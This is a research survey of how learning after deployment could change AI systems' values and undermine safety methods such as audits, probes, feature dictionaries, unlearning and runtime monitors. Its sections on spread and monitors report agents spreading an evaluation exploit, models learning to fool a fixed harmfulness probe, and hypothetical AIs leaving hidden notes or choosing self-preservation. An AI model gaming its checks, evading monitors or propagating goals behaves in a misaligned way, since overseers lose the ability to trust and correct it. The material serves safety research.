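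*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which values themselves might change. In one, the developer loses control over the training data. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct. A system that keeps learning after release would get much of its training from its job, which would in effect be a further stage of post-training that rewards whatever counts as success there. The post compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their pay depends on billable hours. It adds that tasks lasting weeks might encourage a system to plan towards distant outcomes.

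Models have already learned unwanted behaviour from the signals of real users. Cursor's model learned to make broken tool calls, and GPT-4o learned to be sycophantic. Neither case shows a model pursuing approval, or any other outcome, by new means in settings unlike the one where it was rewarded.

The post's suggested remedy is character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values. A company that updates its model every day could include a little character training in each update. That would restore some developer control over the training mixture, but nobody has published a test of whether such a small amount would outweigh the rest of the training.

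### Reflection that reorganises values

Value systematization is AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person who starts with ordinary intuitions about promises, fairness and kindness might become a utilitarian, who cares chiefly about maximising welfare. This can lead to admirable results, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible ones, such as a plan to end suffering by killing everyone who could suffer.

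The argument that this could happen to an AI system requires the agent to reflect on its goals, to carry that reflection as far as its most general values, and to store the conclusions. Memory makes the last step easy. The middle step is the most doubtful, because an agent can work out how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing. The post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with it here, and gives four possible triggers:

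- Two values conflict, as when helping a user would cause harm.
- The agent faces a new situation in which nobody's preferences are clear.
- Its picture of the world changes. For instance, an agent that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist.
- The developer asks for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will reach values it endorses after careful thought.

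Herd calls a similar process value crystallization and leaves open whether it would improve or worsen alignment. The outcome might depend heavily on where the agent starts and what it encounters on the way.

The closest experiment so far found stability. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either saved it or declared itself finished. Depending on the run, the model was told to become better, become happier, or do anything at all. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models. They also persisted through a 101-round run of GPT-4o, even though in that model's improvement runs about 30% of the distinct words in the prompt were typically new each round.

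This is weak evidence about reflection, however. Stroganov measured what the prompts stated, not whether the models acted on them. The weights never changed, and nothing in the set-up rewarded a departure from honesty. The long GPT-4o run may also have involved little real reconsideration. At round 50, the model described its revision as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". The two Claude models stopped on their own in every run, after about three rounds on average, so their values had few opportunities to drift.

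A written statement of values can affect what an agent does. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements favouring either openness to change or its opposite, conservation, and had them improve programs over 15 sessions. Agents given different values wrote different kinds of program. With scores standardised within each of six tasks, a randomly chosen "openness" run would outscore a "conservation" run about 79% of the time. When agents could revise their own values, the differences in performance narrowed, as the best groups got worse and the worst improved. The revisions may have moved the agents back towards the model's usual dispositions, but performance scores can't establish that.

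### Goals that favour their own transmission

The remaining pathway is memetic spread, in which values pass between running copies, or instances, of a model. Alex Mallen set out the argument in a May 2025 essay for Redwood Research.

1. One instance can influence later ones through stored memory, shared files or further training.
2. Occasionally, an instance adopts a long-term goal that it can serve by gaining influence.
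3. Such a goal gives the instance a reason to make later instances share it.
4. Many goals of this kind are dangerous.

A disposition too rare to appear in testing could therefore become common in use. Mallen imagines an AI that objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something trivial about this, but occasionally it leaves a note, in a memory that people can't read, urging later instances to care about the issue too. An instance whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet has no reason to pass that goal on to later instances.

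Mallen called the risk speculative, because there were no clear examples and it wasn't obvious what medium the values would spread through. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* called spread during use the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its overseers. A goal that first appears after release doesn't have to survive training or evade pre-release audits. The essay still considered this route quite unlikely for current systems, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning. It found that only one of five companies' reports on their models, Anthropic's on Claude Mythos, discussed the risk. It also found that Anthropic relied largely on the same weaknesses for reassurance, a reassurance that will fade as models improve.

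Redwood Research cites as a precedent the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. The episode supports the idea that a trait can spread through a public channel. It is much weaker evidence about long-term goals, since an offensive persona can be repeated even if nothing is trying to preserve it.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that bad goals supplied by a prompt could reach later agents through memory. This happened in 58% of runs when the prompt stated the goal, 18% when it described only values, and none of the control runs.

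*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead agents to pass them on through messages and files. Harmful ideas, such as AI supremacy, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. In a team of six coding agents, AI supremacy spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash but not among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all transmission. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

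They also estimate that the idea spreads when each agent carrying it meets more than roughly 1/p others, where p is the chance of converting each one. If p is 20%, that means meeting more than about five others.

In longer chains of agents, the ideas often changed as they spread. A message about AI rights became a general invitation to treat the next agent as real, and agents kept passing it on at much the same rate after the original position had faded. This complicates Mallen's argument, because selection favours whatever gets copied, and a request to pass something on may outlast the goal that first motivated it. Some messages that the researchers optimised for spreading did keep their content, so this loss of content isn't a reliable safeguard.

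In both experiments, researchers supplied the initial goal or idea. The results are evidence about how goals and ideas spread, but they don't show how often a dangerous goal would arise by itself. There is reason to think ordinary shortcuts would spread more easily than long-term goals, because a note that helps an agent finish its current task gets reused right away, while a plan for gaining influence next year may bring no benefit until then.

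A Google DeepMind experiment described by Import AI (2026) fits that expectation. A hundred agents worked on 71 open problems and shared their successful submissions in a library. One agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and the trick spread through the library and then through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, and others later objected without human prompting. The agents had abandoned a restraint to succeed at the task, which had been their goal from the start.

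Groups can also behave differently from their members when no agent sets out to spread anything. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of individually aligned agents and found that conformity could drive the populations into stable misaligned states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction could amplify, create or overturn preferences, depending on the number of agents.

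### The alignment drift hypothesis

Misalignment might also accumulate through random change. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers use fixed and unreliable measures to select for alignment each time.

Clymer and colleagues compare alignment to a warm pot in a cold room. Heat concentrated in a pot is an unusual arrangement, so random motion disperses it. Alignment might be an equally unusual arrangement of weights or memories. But developers would notice open misalignment and correct it, so a system would have to drift into misalignment that stays hidden, which is also an unusual arrangement. The hypothesis therefore depends on three further claims: there are far more ways to be covertly misaligned than to be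 aligned, a system can move from one to the other without its performance suffering along the way, and long training tends to end in covert misalignment. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

One of their toy models shows how correction could fail. A detector's score is the system's true alignment plus an error, capped at 1. Training raises this score, and because the true value and the error are added together, it raises both equally. In the simplified version below, a random nudge lowers true alignment by 0.1 in each round, and training then restores the score to 1.

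| Round | True alignment after the nudge | Detector's score | True alignment after correction | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

After ten rounds, the score is still 1 but true alignment is 0.5. Alignment no longer fell to zero when the team added a penalty for fooling the detector, making the model worse at its work. Such a penalty could arise, for instance, if the detector relies on internal signals that the model also needs for reasoning.

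In their other model, 10,000 simulated agents drift at different rates, and developers replace those they catch drifting. This also removes the fastest drifters, so the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of time. If it fell by ten percentage points in the first ten steps, it would take until step 100 to fall by another ten. How fast the share falls depends on how many slow-drifting agents there are at the start, which nobody knows for real systems.

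The accompanying experiment tested only the first half of the hypothesis, that systems drift when nothing selects for alignment. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions and gave it invented e-mails in which it had to choose between acting lawfully and preserving itself. In one, the model could honestly assess a proposed law requiring off-switches for AI, or exaggerate the difficulties to protect its own freedom. Llama's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini made more misaligned choices at first and then fewer as training continued, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and called the results inconclusive. Choices in e-mails are also a limited measure of what a system would pursue over months.

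They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that was not trained to be harmless or honest but whose written reasoning appears mostly benign. They leave the question open for more capable systems, which may be better at hiding misalignment.

### Reasons to expect harmless change or stability

A reader who commented on the drift post argued that breaking a model's fine-tuning should move it back towards the base model, the text predictor that existed before post-training. The reader thought this might produce incoherent bad behaviour but saw no obvious reason why it would produce a coherent bad goal. If a company rewards task completion and gets a ruthless agent, they added, that is the expected result of training for the wrong thing and shouldn't count as drift. They also doubted the assumption that powerful systems will begin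 aligned and developers need only keep them that way.

Reversion fits the lost refusals in fine-tuned models fairly well, but it doesn't explain the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced in a base model, which had no safety training to lose.

Character training offers another reason for optimism, though the claim that a well-trained character would withstand months of learning is still conjecture. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) provides some evidence on consistency. It compares the values that simulated personas expressed in their first two conversations with those in their whole history. On a strict measure, 1.9% of personas drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. However, researchers had assigned these roles, and playing a role consistently isn't the same as keeping a trained character. The values of the simulated population as a whole were also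 distorted, even though few individual personas drifted.

A goal stored in text is easier to discover than one stored in weights. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* notes that misalignment has to pass between agents through observable channels, such as memory files, messages and shared code. It predicts that nobody will monitor all of them, because of cost, privacy and security. A disadvantage of text is that an agent whose learned personality consisted entirely of files could copy itself by copying those files, without stealing any weights.

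### What learning in use could improve

The ability to learn after release could help with alignment as well. When a system misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, a developer could quickly retrain it on that case. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests this might last better than another line in the system prompt. It is unclear whether methods that work for skills would work equally well for values. Zhao's results give reason for caution, because agents that stored examples of refusals then refused too much.

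Memory could also improve a system's reports about itself. Some systems delete a model's earlier reasoning from its context, so the model may lack the information it needs to explain an action. A detailed record would help an honest model explain its actions better, but the model could still misreport what the record contains. In one of Stroganov's test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 said the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in its system prompt when it didn't appear at all, and admitted the mistake only when challenged.

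If an agent's memories were readable, monitors could examine them as well as its answers and actions. A commenter on the continual-learning post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it says, and may be harder to fake. Researchers could test this by comparing an agent's stored notes with its later choices. But if developers then trained agents to keep reassuring notes, the notes could become less reliable, as the detector did in Clymer's toy model.

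## How far each alignment research agenda depends on a fixed model

Researchers can detect a change in a model's goals or safeguards only with methods that still work after the change. Most alignment research develops its methods on fixed models, but some agendas depend on the model staying fixed much more than others. Evaluations depend on this more than theorems about self-modifying agents do, because an evaluation score describes a single checkpoint, while the theorems are about change.

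### A test for dependence

Three questions help to establish how much an agenda depends on a fixed model:

1. Is its claim about one checkpoint, a training method or a running system?
2. Which kinds of change void the claim?
3. What does it cost to establish the claim again?

Claims about refusals depend on fixed weights to different degrees. "This checkpoint refused 98% of harmful requests" describes one set of weights, and later training can make it false of the product. "This training procedure produces models that refuse" can stay true after a customer fine-tunes one of those models, although it no longer describes the customer's copy. "A filter checks every answer before the user receives it" describes a running system and stays true while the filter runs, even if the weights change, but the filter may become less accurate.

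An expired result is a serious problem only if renewing it is slow or expensive. A provider could run a one-minute test after every update, but not a three-month audit.

Many methods have been able to avoid these questions because the developer is the last to change the model. As long as nothing changes the model after training and testing, a safeguard has to withstand hostile inputs but not further learning. Refusals that ten training examples could remove are adequate as long as nobody trains the model on those examples. If the model keeps learning from its users, their data comes after the safety training and can overwrite its effects. The developer can then remain the last to change the model only by intervening again after each update, instead of once before release.

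The ranking below is a judgement based on how each method works. There is little direct evidence of what survives an update, except for probes, features and steering vectors.

### Evaluations and audits

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The result applies to one checkpoint, with particular tools and a particular amount of effort spent on drawing out its abilities. Alarming results tend to stay true longer than reassuring ones, because a model that can do something dangerous will probably still be able to after an update, or could quickly relearn it. A reassuring result no longer holds once the model learns the dangerous skill.

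A model can also become more dangerous by learning about a harmless subject. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of cross-domain transfer, in which progress in one ability improves an unrelated one, and cite evidence that pre-training on code improves reasoning in ordinary language. Repeating an evaluation can also be expensive, since OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss simulated an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget.

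Behavioural audits test models for bad conduct. Automated tools such as Petri can put a model through thousands of scenarios, so an audit of a frozen checkpoint is fairly easy to repeat. An assistant with months of memories is harder to audit, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* finds a drawback in each method. Synthetic memories make the audit more expensive, and auditing the system at regular intervals during use takes a lot of resources. Auditing without realistic memories would save money, but the results might not carry over to the system in use. The post is cautiously optimistic about this last option for systems that learn through text and can't move far from the tested checkpoint.

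In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. The result is evidence about the auditors' techniques, so it still holds when that model changes. But techniques that can find a flaw introduced in one round of training may not find one that has built up over months of use.

Chan suggests that metamorphic testing might be easier to renew. It checks whether a system responds the same way to inputs that deserve the same treatment, so testers don't need to know the correct response. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even after the laws change. But a model that helped everyone write malware would also pass a consistency test, and Chan doubted that the method would be sufficient. Nobody had applied it to continual learning when she spoke in 2025.

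### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose specific knowledge, while pre-training data filtering keeps the knowledge out from the start. Either way, the claim that a checkpoint lacks certain information can become false if the model gets that information from any new source. Unlearning is usually more fragile because it may only hide the knowledge, as Tamirisa's TAR method apparently did. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* held up much better.

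If a model trained on filtered data keeps learning in use, the provider could screen what users send, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could supply the removed material one piece at a time. That would be much harder to catch than a fine-tuning dataset, which a provider can inspect as a whole. An agent might also come across descriptions of the monitoring systems around it, which developers may have tried to keep out of its training data. If the system stores what it learns as text, the provider can filter what it kept. The provider could also switch off learning for suspicious exchanges.

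Filtering material out of training data is easy at first but hard to redo once a model has learned that material. The developer then has to train a new model from scratch or go back to an earlier checkpoint, losing everything else the system has learned since.

### Probes after an update

A mechanistic interpretability audit studies a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to learn how it computes its answers. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, for instance to detect harmful requests. Developers fit it to labelled examples from one checkpoint. After the model is updated, the probe still produces scores, but they may no longer mean the same thing.

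Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to two open models with about two billion and seven billion weights. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes, and measured the probes' AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

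| Update | Cases in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Cases in which AUC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families of methods) | 0.8% to 3.3% | None |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same adapters merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter on a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

A probe's subject mattered as much as the update. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. AUC also understates the practical loss. Harmfulness probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUC, but when Duan limited them to flagging 1% of harmless prompts, their median detection rate fell by ten percentage points.

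New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. An old probe can fail anyway if the update shifts the activations. Suppose a probe reads a single number and flags any prompt above 0, and that harmful prompts average 1 and harmless ones −1. If an update adds 1.5 to every activation, the averages become 2.5 and 0.5. The prompts keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the probe now flags most harmless prompts too. A tester can measure the shift by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, and then subtract it.

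Duan repaired probes in a similar way, with a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the mapping worked in all of them without new labels. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half its lost AUC or get back above 0.70. But the probes for personal information returned to about their original level, at 0.853 to 0.861 compared with 0.855 before the updates. Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would fail, so that testers with a limited budget could check those first.

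Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests still worked after much larger changes. Tsatsos fitted them to four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's output. The direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry explains part of this, since a probe that measures along one direction keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation after a 30° turn.

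Differences in method may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming. Duan used the same set for the most stable of the four probes. Tsatsos also selected the layers that worked best, while Duan included early layers. A probe for harmful requests in a well-chosen layer may therefore be fairly durable, but this is little evidence that a probe for personal information would be.

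Even a probe that still works after the model changes may need a new threshold. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's original probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and this rose to 38% to 68% when the same probes were used on the reasoning models.

Developers can also build probes to work across models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by how far its activations lie from those of several hundred fixed examples. Different models can share this description even if their layers differ in size. Probes moved to a new model kept, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, and the move only required running the fixed examples through that model, without labels. Some probes transferred poorly, however. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common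 misconceptions, AUC fell from 0.89 to about 0.73.

A probe can also remain accurate after the model has begun to use the information differently. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained a model on 2,000 news texts labelled as written by a person or an AI. The model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages improved, but its answers about chat messages became systematically wrong. Probes reading its activations on the texts themselves changed little. Testers therefore need to check both that a probe is still accurate on labelled texts and that its scores still predict what the model does.

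### Features and steering vectors after an update

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents, and an auditor can then look for features connected with deception or refusal. Updating the model often invalidates less of the dictionary than of the auditor's notes on what its features do.

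In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries fitted to base models described the activations of the corresponding chat models only 7% to 9% worse. But when they listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in each version of Gemma-2-2B, only five features were on both lists. Using the chat model's list to suppress refusals cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while using the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. An auditor who relied on the base model's list would have missed most of the chat model's refusal mechanism.

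Refitting the dictionary doesn't always solve this. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained two models on their own output for five generations and compared them with models trained on real text. The original dictionaries described the synthetic-data models less and less well. Refitting them largely restored the overall description, but in the smaller model, task-relevant information remained spread over more features, so single features were less useful. In the larger model, the effect varied by layer. Ordinary updates probably do less harm than this training, which by the fifth generation had left the smaller model with more than twice the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its counterpart trained on real text.

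Compression again does less damage. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing half the weights of a Gemma 3 model by a careful method raised the share of variation that its dictionary failed to explain from 1.1% to only 2.4%, while a cruder method raised it to 7.7%.

Fine-tuning can quickly change the mechanism behind a model's refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction in the activations that controls refusals drifted in every model it examined, with the largest shift early in training, so an auditor can't assume that a short fine-tuning run is harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching models to refuse. Training on written reasoning about safety decisions produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models studied. A developer who switches to that method needs a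 new mechanistic audit, even if the refusal scores stay the same.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by strengthening or removing such directions, called steering vectors, in its activations. They can do this while the model runs or by editing its weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to remove refusals, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning on general instructions, about 0.1% of which contained refusals, raised it to 61%. After reinforcement learning on other data, it was 7%. The two runs differed in too many ways to show which kind of training better preserves the effects of steering.

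Fine-tuning restored the behaviour but undid only 0.4% of the edit on average. Someone who inspected the weights would have found the edit almost intact and might have assumed that it still worked. The restored behaviour in this experiment was a safeguard, but if a developer used the same editing technique to install a safeguard, later training could stop it from working.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes how to use one model's dictionary as the starting point for another's, which saves some of the computation in each renewal. The new dictionary still needs checking, because Galichin's results are about the role of the features, and a good overall fit doesn't establish that role.

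### Methods that developers can repeat

Learning from human feedback and character training depend partly on a fixed model. Changing a checkpoint voids its test results but doesn't discredit either method, because the developer can apply the method again after an update. The developer then has to run both new training and new tests. This would take less work if small, targeted edits could correct a model's safety behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues found no method that allowed such edits while also preserving the model's general ability and keeping its refusals from depending on a few fragile components.

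Runtime monitors check requests, answers or activations while people use the system. A monitor that reads only text can keep working after the weights change, although its threshold may not suit the system's new style. A monitor that reads activations has all the problems of probes.

Either kind is at greater risk if the system learns from the monitor's outputs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to lower a harmfulness probe's score. With a fixed probe, the models learned to move their activations to the side the probe classed as harmless while still giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much less common. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. A newly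 fitted probe could still detect harmfulness afterwards. The updates needed no new labels because the researchers reused their original 1,500 labelled examples.

A monitor may not need refitting if it uses the activations of a model that doesn't change. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector used the original model's activations to judge the answers of a version that had received further training. A detector fitted to the newer version's own activations missed the same share of deceptive answers, within the margin of error, for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. A provider could therefore keep a frozen copy of the old model to monitor the new one, though it would have to run both. But the detector barely recognised deception that no instruction had prompted, so the result is weak evidence about whether it would catch a model that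 lies of its own accord.

Broader protocols for supervising an untrusted model at work depend on how that model stores and shares what it learns.

### Agendas that expect change

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge work that they couldn't assess unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If a developer uses the method only to train a model before release, it has the same weakness as other post-training. If the developer uses it continuously, it produces judgements about current outputs, and no single change to the model voids all of them. A commenter on the June continual-learning post suggested that debater and judge could learn together, which might help when a debater has learned to exploit the judge's biases. The main risk is that the debater improves faster than the judge, so the developer still has to check the judge from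 time to time.

Theoretical work on corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, can examine whether an agent that could rewrite itself would preserve that disposition. Research on "tiling agents" examines when an agent that modifies itself or builds a successor will pass on its goals. Theorems of this kind still hold after a company updates a product, but they apply only to agents that satisfy their assumptions, and nobody knows how to check whether a large neural network does. An agenda's low dependence on a fixed model therefore doesn't show how useful it is at present. A developer may learn far more about a product from a capability evaluation that will be out of date next month than from a theorem about idealised agents.

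### In defence of studying frozen models

Research that depends heavily on a fixed model can be legitimate. Many products still use the same weights for weeks or months, and researchers can't measure a change without an accurate description of the model before it. Keeping the model fixed also lets them separate the effects of a treatment from those of the model's own learning.

Such research should specify when its results stop applying. Auditors could state that their findings cover one checkpoint with an empty memory and a named set of tools, that the findings no longer hold after any fine-tuning, and that quantization calls for a spot check. Duan's results support treating fine-tuning and quantization differently, at least for probes. These conditions are more useful than an expiry date because a system can change a great deal in a day or hardly at all in a year.

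| Agenda | Dependence | Object verified | Changes that void the result | Cost of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Strong | One checkpoint, with given tools and effort | Fine-tuning, new tools or memories, learning in use | High for worst-case tests |
| Behavioural audits | Strong | Conduct of one checkpoint in the tested scenarios | Changes to weights, prompt or memory | Moderate if automated, high with realistic memories |
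| Mechanistic audits | Strong | Internal workings of one checkpoint | Fine-tuning, a new training method | Refitting the dictionary and rechecking its features |
| Probes | Strong | One property as one checkpoint encodes it | Fine-tuning often, quantization rarely | Low if unlabelled realignment works, otherwise new labels |
| Unlearning | Strong | Missing or suppressed knowledge in one checkpoint | Fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated data; documents in the context | Repeating the unlearning and the attacks on it |
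| Pre-training data filtering | Strong | Knowledge missing from one checkpoint | Later exposure to the material | Return to an old checkpoint, or training from scratch |
| Learning from feedback, character training | Partial | A training method and the checkpoint it produced | Later training, for the checkpoint's results | Another round of training and testing |
| Runtime monitors | Partial | A running system, with thresholds from an older checkpoint | New styles of output, learning from the monitor's verdicts | Recalibration on current outputs |
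| Continuous scalable oversight | Weaker | Judgements of current outputs | A system that outgrows its judge | Part of running costs, plus checks on the judge |
| Theory of corrigibility and self-modification | Weaker | A class of idealised agents | None for the theorem, but real systems may not meet its assumptions | None for the theorem, unknown for checking the assumptions |

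## Testing how a system changes over time

Nobody could repeat every evaluation for each user's copy of a learning assistant, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying the learning process before release. Evaluators would run many copies of a system through long simulated use, record how each one changes, and use the records to predict how copies in real use will develop.

### The behavioural profile

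The full internal state of a learning system is hard to evaluate because it has a huge number of dimensions, most of which don't correspond to any feature of behaviour, and evaluators can't compare it across systems. Psychologists face a similar problem, and they describe people by fairly stable traits instead of by everything that has happened to them. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise use a behavioural profile, b(s,t), to summarise a system after turn t of session s. The profile contains capabilities, which are things the system can do, such as planning ahead or helping with a chemical synthesis, and propensities, which are things it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or telling the truth. The behavioural trajectory is the path of this profile over time.

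The profile leaves out the particular facts a copy has stored and the permissions it has. Evaluators have to track these separately, because two copies with the same scores can pose different risks if only one of them has stored a customer's billing records or can send e-mail.

### The procedure

1. Evaluators start many copies from the release version and put each through many sessions of simulated use. The inputs can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices about what to do next.
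2. The copies receive feedback and learn from it through the same mechanisms as the real product.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities.
4. They map the profiles that the copies reached and how often each kind of use led there.
5. They train a predictive monitor on the records. Each training example pairs a state and the interactions that followed it with the profile measured afterwards.
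6. After release, the monitor takes a deployed copy's current state and likely inputs, and forecasts its profile with a stated uncertainty.

Pausing learning in step 3 keeps the copies from learning from the tests, which was one of Chan's concerns, but a system could still recognise the sandbox and behave differently there.

The map from step 4 describes what a population of copies could become, while the monitor's forecast concerns one copy. For harmless use, the map matters more because it shows how often ordinary customers will end up with an unsafe assistant. The forecast matters more against an attacker, who can choose a course that nobody simulated, because a good monitor might flag that course as unusual while it is under way.

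### An invented example

Suppose a developer is testing an office assistant that learns by saving notes. The developer runs twenty copies for 200 sessions each, under three patterns of use. Every fifty sessions, the developer pauses learning and gives every copy the same 200 harmful requests. The lowest refusal rate the developer will accept is 85%. The figures in the table are invented averages.

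| Pattern of use | Copies | Start | Session 50 | Session 100 | Session 150 | Session 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | 8 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Security research | 6 | 98% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| Users who object to refusals | 6 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 84% | 72% |

Three of the six copies in that group finally refuse 96% of the requests and the other three refuse 48%, so the average of 72% doesn't describe any of them. At session 100, all six had scored between 94% and 96%.

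The developer can conclude that users who object to refusals can push this assistant below its limit. It can't tell how often, since three failures in six copies give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 88%. If all six security copies declined at the same steady rate, a monitor could reasonably forecast a refusal rate of about 88% at session 250. A forecast that they will cross the limit around session 325 would be much less reliable, because it assumes that the trend continues well beyond the data.

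The good result for office work is also limited by its sample of eight copies. Even if 31% of such copies fell below the limit within 200 sessions, a sample that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 copies without a failure. A safety case could cite that result only for the simulated kind of use. It wouldn't cover a customer who does office work for 100 sessions and then starts objecting to refusals, or a change that the requests didn't measure, such as a new willingness to reveal client data.

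### Experiments that follow a path

Several research groups have already carried out parts of this procedure. Zhao and colleagues retested their agents every 20 steps as the agents learned from harmless household tasks, and found that they grew less safe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* reports a test that followed 50 sampled conversations from each branching set to a depth of 101, with 50 random seeds for each model and prompt. Safety began to fall at a depth of about three or four and then declined more gradually.

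A system can also become safer as it learns. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) tested an agent as it learned from 60 simulated physical tasks, freezing its memory every 20 tasks to repeat the same 90 tests. The share of test tasks it completed safely rose from 20.0% to 42.2%. This agent's memory was designed to store ways of avoiding hazards, whereas Zhao's agents mostly stored ways of getting things done, which may explain why Zhao's agents became less safe instead.

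*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the proposal. The researchers built a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's e-mail, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 task sequences, the assistant first does ordinary work and may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switch off learning and give it new tasks that test its safety. A paired copy that never learned takes the same tests.

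Across three models, the copies that had learned failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while paired copies that had not learned failed none. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the copy without learning would pass and the other would fail. Over all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the failure rates were 32% with learning and 24% without. Even these aren't rates for ordinary use, since the researchers were looking for failures. Learning also improved task completion in the final tests, from 35.7% to 47.2%.

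The pairing is the most useful part of the design because it helps separate harm caused by learning from harm the original model would have caused anyway. But each sequence contains only five learning tasks, so the benchmark can't show what happens over months.

Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using recorded production conversations to estimate how a new model will behave after release. The method gave strong results across OpenAI's GPT-5 series, but it can miss rare failures and the effects of new abilities, and it needs private data that only developers have. If the system learns, the users in recorded conversations also can't react to what the changed system says.

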